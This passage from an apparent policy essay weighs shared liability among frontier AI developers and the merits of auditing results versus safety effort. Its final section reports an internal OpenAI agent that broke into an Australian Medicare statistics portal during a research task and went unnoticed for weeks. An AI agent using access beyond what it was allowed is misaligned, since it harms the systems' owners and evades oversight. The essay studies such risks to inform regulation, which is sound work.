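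Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, instead proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which the government could estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman bases the idea on American state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails.

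Friedman argues that victims would receive more, and that developers would watch each other because each would be exposed to the others' mistakes. Developers could agree on safety practices, share tools that make AI safer, or set up a joint insurance fund with lower premiums for careful members. His shorter article, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, adds that this would shift some responsibility from slow-moving regulators to companies that understand the technology better.

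Suppose there are five developers, each with assets of 200. If one of them causes 1,000 of harm, all five lose everything and the victims receive the full amount. The measure that lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points is still worth only 0.2 to the developer that takes it, but it is now also worth 0.2 to each of the other four. The scheme therefore leads to more safety only if the other developers put pressure on the first one or help to pay for the measure.

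They may find this hard, because the measure is hidden from them too and a developer has good reason to keep competitors away from its security systems and research. Each of the four would also prefer the other three to pay. Friedman's suggested formula wouldn't solve this, because hiring more people to read monitoring logs doesn't change a developer's computing power, model size or revenue. The formula would reward hidden safety work only if it included audit findings.

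Friedman responds to the objection that developers will take more risks if others share the bill. He argues mainly that the others should pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own assets, so that it still loses everything it has. He recognises that it might be unwise to let a company fail if it is close to an important safety discovery. In that case the others could pay earlier, perhaps as a loan. He also points out that limited assets already encourage excessive risk, and that the public bears the cost.

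Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding developers liable. If victims can't trace the harm or prove who caused it, there are no unpaid damages to share. Some catastrophes could also cost more than the whole industry owns. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

### Inspecting results or inspecting effort

An auditor can inspect results, such as how often a model gives wrong answers, or effort, such as how many people read the monitoring logs. These two kinds of inspection give the bank different information to use in bargaining.

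When a safety measure benefits the buyer by preventing frequent failures, it is better to inspect its results than the developer's spending, because the bank cares how many wrong answers its customers get. A report on the error rate lets the developer charge for a better model and leaves it free to look for cheaper methods. The report need not reveal how much the developer has saved on repairs and damages, although a bank that knows the business well may be able to guess.

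Auditors can learn much less from results about rare failures. Suppose a careless developer's agent deletes a client's files once in 10,000 tasks. An auditor who tested it on 1,000 tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no deletions, and would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. No ordinary series of tests would be enough to assess the risk of an event such as the theft of a model's weights, so the auditor has to examine the precautions themselves.

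But a developer can produce effort that looks good and achieves little, for example by hiring reviewers who only skim the logs. If the bank sees the effort but not the savings, the developer may also prefer a safety programme with unpredictable results, as in Skrzypacz's model. An auditor who examines the budget also learns what safety costs. If the bank gets this information, it can use it to hold up the developer, and if a regulator that can't commit to a standard gets it, the regulator can ratchet the standard up.

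Who receives an audit report matters as much as what the auditor inspects. A bank should see results that affect the system's value to it. For measures that mainly save the developer money, it may be better to show the details to an auditor or regulator but not to the bank. A regulator that wants to learn the true cost of safety would have to promise not to use some of what it learns.

### What outsiders could see in late 2026

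Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers that break the rules. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so customers don't automatically see what it sees. This confidentiality limits hold-up over own-cost measures but does little to help a developer charge for buyer-benefit ones. Similarly, the audits in Illinois's SB 315 help a developer raise its price only if customers can learn what the auditor found.

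Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord. In the same month, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could see safety effort that no test of the finished model would reveal. How much this helps customers will depend on what the evaluators may publish and whether the company can dismiss them.

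An incident in Australia shows how much outsiders can miss. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
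|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office has learned of the incident | About 19 September | 92 |

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. But the government couldn't have known this in June, because its own systems hadn't detected the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that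 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also look into the government's failure to notice.

A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell the government within three days of recording the incident, the email would have arrived by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the breach only when it went back over billions of evaluation and training runs. A deadline that starts at discovery can also make a developer less willing to look for incidents. A regulator would have to inspect the developer's monitoring to shorten those 54 days, and monitoring is a form of effort rather than a result.

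A customer or regulator who tested only the models OpenAI sells would probably not have found the problem either. According to Information Age, the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models.
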